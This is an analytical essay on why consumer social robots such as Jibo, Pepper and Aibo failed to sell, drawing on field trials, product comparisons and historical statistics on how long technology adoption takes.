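In a shop or an office, people other than the user decide whether a robot is allowed in. Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues (2025) describe in *Into the Wild* how they tried to place a multilingual robot in two public settings in Britain. The robot was built on Furhat, a talking robot head, and needed only a table.

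At a university's student services centre, the researchers spent time with support staff to learn what students ask, then agreed with a new manager on a trial date in January 2024. Shortly before that date, the management changed again and the new managers cancelled the trial. The researchers showed them videos and every dialogue the robot might use, and ran the study just before the next academic year, more than half a year late for reasons unrelated to the robot.

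Staff at a charity for refugees and asylum seekers, where one of the researchers had volunteered for two years, at first refused to have the robot. They changed their minds after seeing it in action, but wanted it in the lounge and not in the room where they worked. A manager suggested that the robot could enrol people in English courses. The staff were reluctant to open their database and the colleges did not cooperate, so the robot was used to explain how to hire a bicycle instead.

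Ashkenazi and colleagues conclude that live demonstrations were essential for overcoming scepticism. Their report, supported by a British public research grant, covers the process of gaining access to the site, not how many visitors used the robot afterwards. A demonstration can evidently win over the people who control a building. The case also shows that staff turnover, access to data and one partner's refusal to take part can delay adoption, and faster progress in robotics would not have shortened these delays.

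### The coffee robot in Stockton

*Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Robb and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week trial of a robot barista in the bistro of a housing complex for people over 50 in Stockton, England. The robot was a Furhat connected to a high-end coffee machine, and the residents named it Basil after the hotel manager in *Fawlty Towers*. Each participant could have one free coffee a day. The researchers wanted to know whether a robot that told stories would keep people coming back longer than one that gave plain facts.

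That question can't be answered because too few people came back. Basil served 44 coffees to 32 people, or about nine a week. One person had four coffees, two had three and five had two. The paper says the remaining 23 people had one each, but the totals for coffees and people add up only if that number is 24. A quarter of the users therefore returned at least once. That share is approximate because residents lost and shared their loyalty cards, so one regular might have been counted as two people, or two people as one regular.

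The robot had plenty of faults. The coffee was lukewarm at first. Basil and the people around it couldn't hear each other at lunchtime. The coffee machine broke down in the second week, and a researcher had to come and repair it. The text on the tablet was too small for some residents, and the menu offered macchiatos to people who, a staff member said, mostly knew "two types of coffee: black and white". One man's cup stayed empty because the robot never heard him, and another participant took the cup away too early.

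Other people didn't want the service. One participant hardly drank coffee, and another preferred talking to a human. The bistro staff nearby were also quicker than the robot. They described it as a "shiny new toy in the corner" that residents tried once and then left alone. Faults and fading novelty both reduce return visits, so this trial can't show how many people would have kept using Basil if it had worked faultlessly.

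The research procedures also made it harder to get a drink. A resident had to scan a card, listen to a fact about the area, order, answer questions on the tablet while the machine was brewing and then hear about the day's activities. New users had to fill in a consent form first. A commercial version could drop most of these steps, so the trial probably underestimates how well a plain coffee robot would do.

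Wilson and colleagues had hoped the robot would free staff to spend time with residents, but staff had to switch it on, reset it, repeat what it said and help people with the tablet. The researchers wryly note that this did give staff more time with residents. The landlord, NorthStar Housing Group, funded the project, and its staff did the extra work. This work came to light through interviews with staff, though only two were interviewed, along with five of the 32 users. The coffee count or a test of residents' satisfaction would not have revealed it.

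### Robots with language models

Although the study appeared in 2026, Basil ran on an older kind of dialogue software with handwritten rules. A language model might have coped better with unexpected answers, but it would not have fixed the temperature of the coffee or the noise in the bistro.

A trial in Paris allows a rough comparison of a robot before and after it gained a language model. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of ARI, a humanoid 1.65 metres tall, with patients and their companions at a day hospital for older people. Twenty people talked to a version without a language model between May and July 2023, and another 43 talked to a version with one between September 2023 and January 2024.

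The average acceptability score rose from 15.5 to 20.8 out of 30, and the ease-of-use score rose from 47.9 to 57.0 out of 100. The robot still fell well short of the 25 and 72 that consumer products are supposed to reach. Only the gain in acceptability was statistically significant, and only among patients.

The researchers credit both the language model and better speech recognition, but they introduced the two at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects. The groups also contained different people, who weren't randomly assigned. The European Union funded the project, and PAL Robotics, which makes ARI, helped run it.

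Each conversation lasted between five and ten minutes, with two researchers in the room. Under the model above, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues measured L + N. Their results suggest that people liked a robot with a language model more on first meeting it, but don't show whether anyone would still talk to it two months later. The language models of 2023 were also far weaker than current ones, so the scores would probably be higher today. A trial as long as the Karotz study, with a current model, would be much more informative about adoption than another set of first impressions.

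### What people would have paid

Hardly anyone in these trials had to pay for a robot. De Graaf's participants could keep the rabbit if they completed the questionnaires and interviews, the families with the reminder robot earned $50, and Basil's coffee was free. A member of the bistro staff doubted that people would have paid even for a single try: "If it cost a pound, they probably wouldn't have."

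Free trials tend to overstate how much interest a robot would attract if it were sold. They may also understate how much it would be used, since people who have paid for something may try harder to get some use out of it. A randomised trial such as the Paro study can measure what a robot does for the people who receive it, and interviews can uncover extra work for staff, but neither shows what a household or care home would give up to have the robot. The Nikkei survey, though small, remains valuable because business customers had to weigh that when deciding whether to renew their Pepper leases.

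Researchers could measure willingness to pay at the end of a home trial with a method economists often use. They ask each household for the highest price it would pay for the robot, then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the household's figure, the household buys the robot at the drawn price. Otherwise, it returns the robot. The household has no reason to exaggerate or bargain, because its answer affects only whether it buys, not the price it pays.

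Asking one group of households what they would pay on the first day, and a comparable group after six months, would also show how much of that amount was due to novelty. If the average fell from $400 to $40 (invented figures), novelty would account for about $360 of the first answer. The second average would have to include households that had lost interest, at whatever they would still pay, because leaving them out would repeat the dropout problem in the Karotz ratings.

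## Explanations tested by comparing products

Jibo was expensive, late, fixed to one spot and poor at conversation, so almost any explanation of why social robots failed will fit it. Other products share one or two of those features without the rest, and comparing them narrows the choice. The main explanations are:

- The price was too high.
- The robots were too poor at conversation.
- They had no job worth doing.
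- A cheaper device did the same things.
- They lacked the services and outside software that surround a phone.
- Their makers designed them badly.
- People lost interest.

### Hoffman's and Bartneck's accounts

In an IEEE Spectrum article written the week Anki shut down, Guy Hoffman defended social robots but admitted that the first ones had failed. His colleagues were blaming immature technology, roboticists who promise too much, the lack of a "killer app" and competition from voice assistants. Hoffman was not convinced, and compared the robots with the Newton, which Apple sold from 1993 to 1998. The Newton cost too much for what it did, and its handwriting recognition worked badly. But Palm soon dominated the market with almost identical devices, and smartphones followed within five years.

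Hoffman thinks the hardest problem is keeping people engaged. The robots handled one exchange at a time, so they couldn't return to an earlier conversation or connect one story with another. He thinks more intelligence could help, but so could simple, repetitive structures like those that hold people's attention for years in board games and soap operas. He wants storytellers to write for robots, and designers to start the companies and hire the engineers. He also notes that Amazon's Echo speaker belongs to a large set of services, while each robot was sold on its own. A robot might do better as part of a football league or a cruise line.

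*Why do all social robots fail in the market?* (Bartneck, 2020) is gloomier. While preparing the timeline for a textbook he co-wrote on human-robot interaction, Christoph Bartneck noticed that almost all the social robots on it had failed. The book, he said, "had become an obituary". He argues that home robots can do few chores besides cleaning floors, which leaves entertainment, and that a few party tricks don't entertain people for long. His argument combines two of the explanations, the lack of a useful job and fading interest.

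His podcast guests had other theories. Amro Najjar of the University of Luxembourg blamed films, advertisements and humanlike bodies for leading people to expect humanlike abilities from robots that then mishear them. Tomas Concha, who led the Jibo project at its new owner, NTT Disruption, thought the original company had promised too much to too broad a market. Frédéric Kaplan, who worked on the original Aibo at Sony's laboratory in Paris, thought such robots had come too early.

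### Cheap robots and expensive ones

High prices put some customers off. One commenter under Whitton's article cancelled an order for Pepper after learning that 12,000 Danish kroner was the monthly charge, not the full price. But Anki, whose robots sold for about $250, also closed.

A second test compares two robot pets. Moflin, from the watchmaker Casio, is a furry robot that squeaks and responds to being stroked. Casio had sold about 10,000 in Japan by the end of May 2025, less than a year after launch, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Sony sold 20,000 of the new Aibo in its first six months, at an American price nearly seven times Moflin's $429. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price, because Sony had a famous name and a waiting group of former owners, but it does show that an 85% lower price doesn't automatically create a mass market.

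Lovot, a home robot from the Japanese company GROOVE X, is even more expensive. GROOVE X's *LOVOT RUBY/AMBER Released as '2026 LIMITED COLOR COLLECTION'* (2026) lists two special editions at 699,600 yen, plus a service fee of more than 9,000 yen a month. Over three years that comes to at least 1.02 million yen, close to the 1.09 million before tax that a household paid for Pepper. GROOVE X builds these editions to order, so it doesn't have to guess demand in advance as SoftBank did. Lovot's presence in the shops shows that a company can find some buyers at that price, but without a sales figure we can't tell how many.

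Aibo and Pepper had the same advertised price in Japan, but Aibo sold about as many units in six months as Pepper sold in total. Kaplan told Bartneck that a dog was a clever choice because people judge it as a different kind of creature and don't compare it with a person. That supports Najjar's theory, though Pepper's compulsory monthly plans also made it more expensive than Aibo. Pepper's emotion software was SoftBank's most ambitious promise, but by November 2016 the company was planning to switch it off, according to Robohub's *Why are some social robots selling well* (2016).

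### Robots that do a chore

People buy robot vacuums to do one job, cleaning floors, and not for conversation. IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) counts 32.72 million home cleaning robots shipped in 2025, up 20.1%. About 24 million of them were vacuums. Shipments of window-cleaning robots rose 70.4% and those of robotic lawn mowers rose 63.8%.

This is the best evidence that a robot needs a job to do. But even robot vacuums are less widespread than shipments suggest. iRobot estimated that 14 to 15% of American households had one at the end of 2020. YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners* puts ownership at 15% in a later survey of 1,070 adults, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* puts it at 13% in February 2026. Pew may have missed some owners, because it asked people whether they had a vacuum and then whether it had AI features. Still,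 American ownership seems to have barely changed in five years. IDC found the fastest growth in the Middle East and Africa (95.6%) and in Central and Eastern Europe (40.3%).

The vacuum maker Roborock says that fewer than 20% of homes worldwide have a robot vacuum and concludes that there is plenty of room to grow. That figure is also consistent with adoption levelling off at about one home in six.

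A useful job doesn't guarantee continued use either. *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) followed nine households with a Roomba for six months. Three adopted it, and the other six were sceptical or rejected it. After two months, all three adopters had given up some cleaning tasks, and one mother no longer swept under the kitchen table three times a day. One man put his coffee table on the couch so the robot could clean properly.

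Three out of nine is the same proportion as in the Karotz rabbit trial. With so few households, the 95% confidence interval for the Roomba runs from about 12% to 65%, so vacuums may do much better than rabbits in general. *Domestic Robot Ecology*, by Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010), draws on the 30-household Roomba study and likewise treats starting to use a robot and keeping it as separate stages, with keeping it the later one.

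SoftBank itself moved from selling companionship to automating chores. Whitton reports that it announced Whiz, a floor-cleaning robot for businesses, for release in February 2019 at $222 a month. A worker steers Whiz around a building once by its handle, and the robot repeats the route on its own, using a laser range finder and a 3D camera. Whitton saw this as a correction to SoftBank's approach with Pepper, which had been to build a sophisticated machine and wait for the market to find a use for it.

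The same company offered Pepper and Whiz to businesses for a monthly fee. At the $15 an hour assumed for Pepper, Whiz's $222 fee would pay for about half an hour of a cleaner's time each day, while Pepper's would pay for 75 minutes of work. Whiz can save that half hour on one battery charge, provided that a worker doesn't spend as long emptying it and moving it between floors. A manager can also check whether the carpet is clean. However, Whitton was describing Whiz before it went on sale, and Pepper had good order numbers at that stage too. Only a renewal rate would show whether Whiz customers were more satisfied than Pepper customers.

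Restaurant delivery robots carry dishes between the kitchen and the tables. If each trip saves a waiter one minute, a robot leased at $550 a month breaks even at 75 trips a day, and the restaurant can count the trips. SoftBank's robotics company is still launching serving robots, so it evidently expects to find customers, but suppliers were once just as confident about Pepper.

### Speech without a moving body

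Jibo's closest competitor was the Amazon Echo, a cylindrical speaker. By November 2016, Amazon had sold more than 4 million Echos, while SoftBank had sold slightly more than 7,000 Pepper robots, according to Robohub. Quartz gave a figure above 10,000 for Pepper that year, still far below the Echo's. The Echo cost $179 and Google's rival speaker $129. Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults had a smart speaker in February 2026, more than twice the share with a robot vacuum, though these figures measure ownership rather than use.

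Lundy Lewis, a professor at Southern New Hampshire University who ran three experiments with Jibo, told Bartneck that once the novelty wore off, the robot was "a fancy echo dot, but for much more money". Robert Cheek, a robotics analyst at Hyundai, argued from an investor's perspective that a $99 speaker could do Jibo's job, because taking pictures, monitoring the home and talking don't require motors.

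At full price, Jibo cost $720 more than an Echo. To choose it, a buyer had to expect the moving body and personality to be worth at least $720 extra, and still think so after the first month. Several of the rival explanations are parts of this calculation. A lower price reduces the extra value a buyer needs from the robot. A useful job increases the extra value the robot provides, while a good substitute reduces it and fading interest shrinks it over time.

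Smart speakers complicate the theory that social robots failed because they were poor at conversation. The Echo of 2016 set timers, played music and gave the weather one request at a time, the same limitation Hoffman found in the robots. It still sold in the millions because its owners mostly wanted music and timers. Poor conversation is a much bigger defect in a product whose purpose is conversation.

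Smart speakers do support the theory about services. The Echo had more than 3,000 outside applications by late 2016. Jibo was also open to outside developers, but an early reviewer, Linus of the video channel Linus Tech Tips, asked why they would bother writing for it when there were an estimated 20 million Echo devices. If one owner in a hundred bought a $5 program, its developer would earn $1 million from 20 million speakers and $500 from 10,000 robots.

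The same arithmetic makes the theory partly circular, because a product attracts services by selling well. Anki avoided the need to attract services through sales by adding Alexa, the Echo's assistant, to its Vector robot, which was priced not far above the Echo. Anki closed soon afterwards, probably before Alexa could make much difference.

### Company without a moving body

Companion apps are strong evidence against the explanation that social robots failed because people don't want artificial company. Robohub reports that Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese-language chatbot, could comment on photographs and carry on a playful conversation, and that it had millions of users by 2016. It had no body and did no chores, and its conversation was primitive compared with that of today's generative AI.

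Xiaoice's millions of users may include everyone who tried it once, and a chatbot is far easier to try than a robot. It doesn't have to be manufactured, and mildly curious people can open it on a phone they already own. Xiaoice therefore shows that many people want artificial company when it costs them almost nothing, but the record of home robots suggests that few want it at $899.

Hoffman would object that a body is worth paying for. In IEEE Spectrum he argues that a physical thing moving in a room creates an emotional bond that a disembodied voice can't, and that this bond is more than novelty. He cites laboratory and field studies, as well as a podcast host and self-described cynic who choked up when Jibo said goodbye. The feeling is real, but the owners who still had their Jibo switched on at the end were the ones most likely to be attached to it.

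The cleanest test would offer people the same character with and without a body, and two companies have come close. NTT Disruption developed a digital Jibo for mobile devices, although Concha conceded to Bartneck that people would not engage with it in quite the same way. Sharp (2026) sells Poketomo, a palm-sized talking robot modelled on a meerkat, and a smartphone app for the same character that costs from 495 yen a month. To measure the body's effect on retention, Sharp could randomly give some new customers the robot and others only the app, then count how many in each group were still talking to Poketomo six months later.

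The comparison products also differ in how much is known about them:

| Product | What it offers | Price | Sales or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuums | One chore | – | About 24 million shipped in 2025 |
| Smart speakers | Speech, music, timers | $129 to $179 in 2016 | 35% of US adults own one, 2026 |
| Whiz | Floor cleaning for businesses | $222 a month | – |
| Restaurant delivery robots | Carrying dishes | – | – |
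| Xiaoice | Chat, no body | – | Millions of users by 2016 |
| Moflin | A pet that doesn't talk | $429 in the US | About 10,000 in Japan by May 2025 |
| Poketomo | A pet that talks | App from 495 yen a month | – |
| Lovot | Companionship | 699,600 yen, plus over 9,000 a month | – |

A dash marks a figure with no firm source. None of the figures measures retention.

### Which explanations survive

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that don't | Result |
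|---|---|---|---|
| Price too high | Jibo, Pepper | Anki's robots; Aibo outselling Moflin | Fails as the only cause |
| Conversation too weak | Pepper | Smart speakers, vacuums, Moxie | Fails as the only cause |
| No job worth doing | Vacuums against Pepper | Xiaoice | Survives for expensive products |
| Cheaper substitute | Jibo against the Echo, Pepper against a tablet | Aibo, Moflin | Survives for robots that mainly talk |
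| No surrounding services | Jibo against the Echo | Vacuums | Weak, since services follow sales |
| Poor design | – | Moxie | Hard to test |
| Interest fades | The Karotz and Vector trials | Devoted owners of Aibo | Survives |

Poor design is the hardest explanation to test because a critic can apply it to any product that has failed. Moxie is the closest thing to a test of Hoffman's advice. Its maker had advisers from Disney and Pixar and still ran out of money, but Hoffman could reply that advisers are no substitute for founders. To make the explanation testable, designers would have to rate new robots before launch and compare the ratings with later user retention.

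Fading interest has the most direct support, because the home trials observed it as it happened. Even GROOVE X, which sells companion robots, treats it as common. Its *First time, another one, this time for sure. A life with 'LOVOT'* (2026) advertises a special offer for people who own another company's home robot and asks them, "Have you stopped turning it on without realizing it?" The company would be unlikely to target lapsed owners if it thought there were only a few. The campaign also included a refund guarantee and an offer for households buying another Lovot, so GROOVE X seems to expect some buyers to change their minds and others to buy again.

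The most plausible account combines the three remaining explanations. Most social robots did little that a phone, speaker or tablet couldn't do, and the pleasure of having one wore off before it justified the extra cost. A robot pet doesn't compete with speakers, but its owners still lose interest.

That account fits the cases, but other accounts might too. Seven explanations, each true or false of a given product, can combine in 128 ways, and there are only about a dozen products to compare. The products also differ in several ways at once. Whiz has a clearer job than Pepper and a lower fee, and nobody can say how it would have sold at $550. The Echo was cheaper than Jibo, arrived years earlier, and had Amazon behind it. A single counterexample such as Anki can rule out price as the whole explanation, but measuring how much price contributed would take an experiment in which similar customers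 are offered the same robot at different prices.

### A successful category with a bankrupt pioneer

Robot vacuums also show how misleading a single company's fate can be. iRobot introduced the Roomba in 2002 and has sold more than 50 million robots, according to *iRobot*, Bondoro's summary of its bankruptcy case. Its revenue peaked at nearly $1.6 billion in 2021, helped by the pandemic, Manufacturing Dive reports. Sales then fell, and a planned takeover by Amazon was not completed. Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) reports that iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under a plan that would leave its shareholders with nothing. Its main manufacturer and lender, the Chinese firm Picea, took over all the shares the next month (iRobot, 2026).

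In the year of that bankruptcy, worldwide shipments of home cleaning robots grew by a fifth. Roborock shipped 5.8 million vacuums, 76.5% more than the year before, and its revenue rose 56.5% to 18.7 billion yuan (Roborock, 2026). People were still buying robot vacuums, but from other companies. A forecaster who followed only iRobot, whose sales peaked in 2021, might have concluded that people had tired of them.

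Unlike Jibo and Anki, iRobot lost customers to companies making much the same product. No rival social robot grew rapidly after Jibo and Anki closed, and the people who wanted a voice assistant at home had already bought a smart speaker.

### Early or wrong

Kaplan accepts that social robots haven't sold but says they are early. He told Bartneck that a robot with no practical use would succeed eventually, and that perhaps neither 2000 nor 2020 was the right time "but 2040 will be". He regards robots that do chores as a different product, whose success isn't evidence about companions. He also thinks Aibo suffered from having no serious competitors. Sony had hoped that Honda or Microsoft would follow it with robots, which would have given shops a reason to set aside a department for them. Good motors also didn't keep getting cheaper the way computers and cameras did.

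Kaplan estimated sales of the first Aibo at around 200,000, more than the roughly 150,000 usually reported, and argued that even this was tiny compared with sales of Sony's PlayStation. Cheek thought Aibo was "absolutely not" a financial success and that Sony kept it partly to look innovative. If Cheek is right, how long Aibo lasted is evidence of Sony's patience more than of demand for the robot.

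Hoffman's comparison with the Newton is easier to check than Kaplan's date because Palm was selling very similar devices in large numbers within a few years. More than seven years after Hoffman's article, no company has sold large numbers of robots very similar to Jibo, Kuri or Cozmo. Social robots may take longer than handheld computers did, but if the comparison allows a delay of any length, it can't be used to predict anything. The Newton is also a single case, like the PC in Gates's essay.

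Low sales could mean either that social robots are early or that the idea is wrong, but retention should differ between the two cases. If the robots are early, the few people who buy them today should be happy with them and keep using them, and the obstacle should be price, awareness or distribution. If the idea is wrong, buyers will gradually stop using them however good the distribution is.

Retention also limits how far sales can take a product. The number of users stops growing when as many people quit each year as start, so

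**users in the long run = sales per year / share of users who quit each year**

A company that sells 10,000 robots a year will level off at 20,000 users if half of them quit each year, and at 100,000 if only a tenth do. For Kaplan's view to be confirmed, sales at more than one company would have to rise for several years after the launch publicity died down, and a clear majority of each year's buyers would have to be still using the robot a year later. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but a company that hopes to be the next Palm should be able to meet them.

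The newest robots are a fair test because language models have removed one of the excuses for earlier failures and some prices are lower. The makers of Moflin and Poketomo have also adopted Kaplan's idea that a robot should change with its owner, so that nobody would want to swap it for a new one. Casio (2026) advertises more than 4 million possible emotional profiles for Moflin, though an owner could hardly tell most of them apart. Poketomo is meant to reveal new sides of itself as its bond with the owner grows.

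Casio's sales targets are modest so far. Voronoi reports that the company hoped to sell 7,000 Moflins in Britain and the United States by the end of March 2026, and about $34 million worth worldwide over three to five years. At the American price, $34 million is roughly 79,000 robots, or between 16,000 and 26,000 a year. The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) is more optimistic, describing a widening range of products, including Mirumi, a small robot that clips onto a bag and turns its head, and repeating a forecast of a $7.37 billion market in 2032. It also describes Aibo as still popular, although Sony had announced three months earlier that it would stop selling the robot in Japan.

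Sharp scheduled a second Poketomo character for release in Japan and Taiwan on 5 December 2026, according to its *Press Releases* (2026). This suggests that the first character sold well enough to justify another. The first has been out for about a year and its app charges a monthly fee, so Sharp can already count how many of the original buyers are still paying.

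## Historical statistics on how long adoption takes

Frédéric Kaplan thinks companion robots have come too early. Sony put its first robot dog, Aibo, on sale 27 years ago, and whether that is a long wait depends on the comparison. It is shorter than the average adoption lag of 45 years that economists found across 15 major technologies. But marketing researchers found that sales of new household products took off after an average of six years, and by that measure robot dogs would be about two decades late.

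The two averages measure different periods in a technology's history. Both come almost entirely from technologies that succeeded, so neither shows how likely a new technology is to succeed.

### Hybrid corn

Much of the later research builds on a study of American farmers. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, separately for each state and crop-reporting district. This reduced each area's history to three numbers: when the curve starts, how steeply it rises and where it levels off. He then explained much of the difference between areas by how profitable the switch was for seed companies and farmers.

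In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) dated the start of adoption in each area to the year when hybrids reached 10% of the corn acreage, which he took as a sign that seed companies were selling suitable seed there in quantity. Parts of Iowa reached 10% in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. He warned against blaming southern farmers for the delay, because breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

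Once the seed was available, farmers could switch quickly. Where the adoption curve had a slope of 1, hybrids went from 12% to 88% of the acreage in four years, and where it had a slope of 0.5, they took eight. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so a farmer who had been getting 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10, while one who had been getting 20 gained only 3 or 4. Areas with high yields switched faster. Even so, almost no farmer planted only hybrids the first time he tried them.

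The lag for hybrid corn depends on the starting date. The breeding method dates from 1918, commercial use began in the early 1930s, and adoption in Iowa reached 10% in 1936. The lag for Iowa is therefore 18 years counted from the breeding method, or about four counted from commercial use.

### Electric motors

In the 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David chose a much later end point. He compared computers, which did not yet seem to be raising productivity, with electricity. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* recounts that light bulbs were available by 1879 and that New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

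David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that output in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year relative to capital and labour for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. After ten years of 5% growth, a factory gets 63% more out of the same inputs, compared with 10% more at 1% growth. The surge began 38 years after the first electricity generating stations.

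Replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor changed little, because belts and shafts still had to carry power to every machine. The bigger gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and redesigned the factory. David and Wright (1999) describe this as a new factory regime that saved fixed capital and raised labour productivity in many operations.

David's 38 years include a long period in which people were already buying and using electricity. A company selling motors in 1910 had customers, whereas Jibo's makers struggled to find enough. His comparison with computers held up fairly well. *Computers and Productivity Growth* cites the economist Robert Solow's 1987 quip that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and notes that American productivity growth began to rise sharply about a decade later. But these are only two cases, and both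 technologies were famous successes.

### Lags across countries

The largest studies measure when a technology reached each country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The 2008 draft reported an average of 47 years and a median of 35, so a minority of very slow cases pulls the average up.

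Comin and Hobijn did not observe the year of adoption directly. They inferred it from the shape of the growth that followed. In simplified form, their equation is

**log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − T) + an effect of national income**

Here t is the current year, T is the year of adoption, and the lag is T minus the year of invention. The logarithm rises steeply just after adoption and then flattens, so a country where growth is slowing sharply must have adopted the technology more recently than one where growth is hardly slowing.

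For steam and motor ships, the 2008 draft measures the adoption lag from the first American steamboat patent in 1788. It dates adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The lag for the same invention therefore ranges from 25 to 171 years, so a forecast for one rich country should not use the world average.

The method also failed to give a usable date for about a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. These dates were either imprecise or impossible, falling more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn reasonably dropped them, but the failure rate is a reason to trust the broad averages more than any single date.

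Later studies with more technologies give similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) reports 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, report 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The averages hide an enormous range:

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
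|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies seem to spread faster. The 2008 draft estimates that countries take 4.3 fewer years to adopt a technology for each decade later it was invented. Starting from 14 years for the personal computer, that trend would reach zero for a technology invented in about 2006, so it can't continue for long.

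Some of the acceleration also comes from how researchers count. The figures for 4G start with the first commercial launch, in Norway, and measure how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The figures for electric cars start with a General Motors prototype and measure cars on the road. A prototype takes years to develop into a product people can buy, so these definitions explain some of the 35-year difference between the two technologies.

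The sample can also leave out countries that adopt late. Comin and Hobijn used data up to 2003 and required more than ten annual observations, so a country whose internet figures began in 2000 was excluded instead of being counted as a slow adopter. This makes recent lags look too short. But the draft finds almost the same trend before 1950, when this problem was much smaller, so the acceleration is probably real even if its recent size is doubtful.

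Fink and colleagues' tractor data have a similar problem at the other end. The median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile lags are all 69 years, which puts adoption in 1961 for a large share of the countries. The median lag for fertiliser also puts adoption in 1961. International farm statistics begin in that year, so these lags probably reflect when data collection started rather than when countries adopted the technologies.

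### Household products

The closest historical comparison for a robot sold in shops comes from *Will It Ever Fly?*, a 1997 paper by the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis. They measured the time from a product's introduction to its takeoff, when sales rose by more than 400% on average.

Golder and Tellis required a larger percentage increase in sales to count as takeoff when existing sales were low, because a small product can easily double its sales. For the 16 product categories introduced after the Second World War, takeoff came after six years on average, when 1.7% of households had the product and its price had fallen to 63% of the original. Categories introduced before the war took 18 years. Many products took off when their price was near $1,000, $500 or $100.

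In Japan, 1.7% of households would be about 800,000 homes. The first Aibo series sold just over 150,000 robots worldwide, far below that level. *Global Takeoff of New Products*, which covers 16 products in 31 countries, finds that products took off fastest in Japan and Norway. Price was not an obvious barrier for every robot, since Jibo started below $1,000 and Anki's robots well below $500, although the $1,000 and $500 price points come from years when a dollar bought more.

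Personal computers took a little longer to take off than the post-war average. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) date the first ones to 1974 and the takeoff to 1982. They write that makers sold only a few thousand a year until 1981, then over 3 million in 1982, a rise of 291%. These figures conflict, because a 291% rise to 3 million implies sales of about 770,000 in 1981. The takeoff date may still be right, but computers probably sold much better in 1981 than "a few thousand" suggests.

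### Where each study starts and stops counting

In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) tracked the spread of jobs involving new technologies by searching patents, job advertisements and earnings calls for phrases associated with those technologies. Silicon Valley and the corridor of cities in the American Northeast produced 56% of the technologies with the largest economic impact. Hiring then spread to other regions and took around 50 years to disperse fully. The average skill level of new jobs fell over time, but high-skilled jobs spread most slowly and stayed concentrated for decades where the technology began.

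| Study | Start | End | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griliches, hybrid corn | 12% of acreage | 88% of acreage | 4 years at a slope of 1 |
| David and Wright, electricity | First generating stations | Surge in factory productivity | 38 years |
| Comin and Hobijn, 15 technologies | Invention | Estimated arrival in a country | 45 years |
| *Will It Ever Fly?*, household durables | Product goes on sale | Sales take off | 6 years after the war, 18 before |
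| Kalyani and colleagues, jobs | Hiring where pioneers work | Hiring spread across regions | About 50 years |

A single technology could have all five lags. For example, a company might put it on sale 20 years after it was invented, sales might take off six years later, and productivity and distant job markets might respond decades after that. Using one row's average to answer a question about another row can produce an error of 40 years.

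None of these end points requires buyers to keep using the product. Acreage comes closest to measuring continued use, because a farmer buys hybrid seed again every year and can go back to the old kind.

### Technologies that never spread

Jibo never became popular, so it has no adoption lag to measure. Datasets of adoption lags leave out such products, which gives their averages survivorship bias.

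Researchers usually state openly that they study technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues limit their sample to major technologies "widely adopted across both rich and poor economies". Comin and Hobijn used 15 technologies from a dataset of 104, according to *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*. Even those 104 were important enough for governments to count. *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the jobs study, followed 29 technologies that went on to disrupt businesses. These samples are sensible for studying how successful technologies spread.

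The results are hard to apply to a technology whose success is still in doubt. Tellis, Golder and Foster (2012) point out in *Predicting Sales Takeoff for Whirlpool's New Personal Valet* that earlier models of product growth typically used sales data beginning at or around takeoff, and so assumed that takeoff would happen. Golder and Tellis's model, applied on the day a product is introduced, predicts the year of takeoff with an average error of 1.9 years, but that error can only be calculated for products that have taken off.

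The correction needs one more number:

**P(adopted by t) = p × G(t)**

Here p is the chance that the technology is ever adopted, and G(t) is the share of successful technologies that people have adopted within t years. The historical studies estimate G(t).

Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of ever being adopted (p = 0.3) and, if it is ever adopted, a 60% chance of being adopted within ten years (G(10) = 0.6). Both numbers are invented. The chance of adoption by year ten is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. A forecaster who used the lag statistics alone would say 60%.

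We can use the same numbers to revise the forecast if ten years pass without a takeoff. Of 100 such products, 18 will have taken off by then, 12 will take off later, and 70 never will. The chance that one of the remaining 82 eventually takes off is therefore 12/82, or about 15%, half the 30% chance it had at launch.

| Chance of ever taking off, judged at launch | Chance of takeoff by year 10 | Chance of a later takeoff, if none by year 10 |
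|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% |
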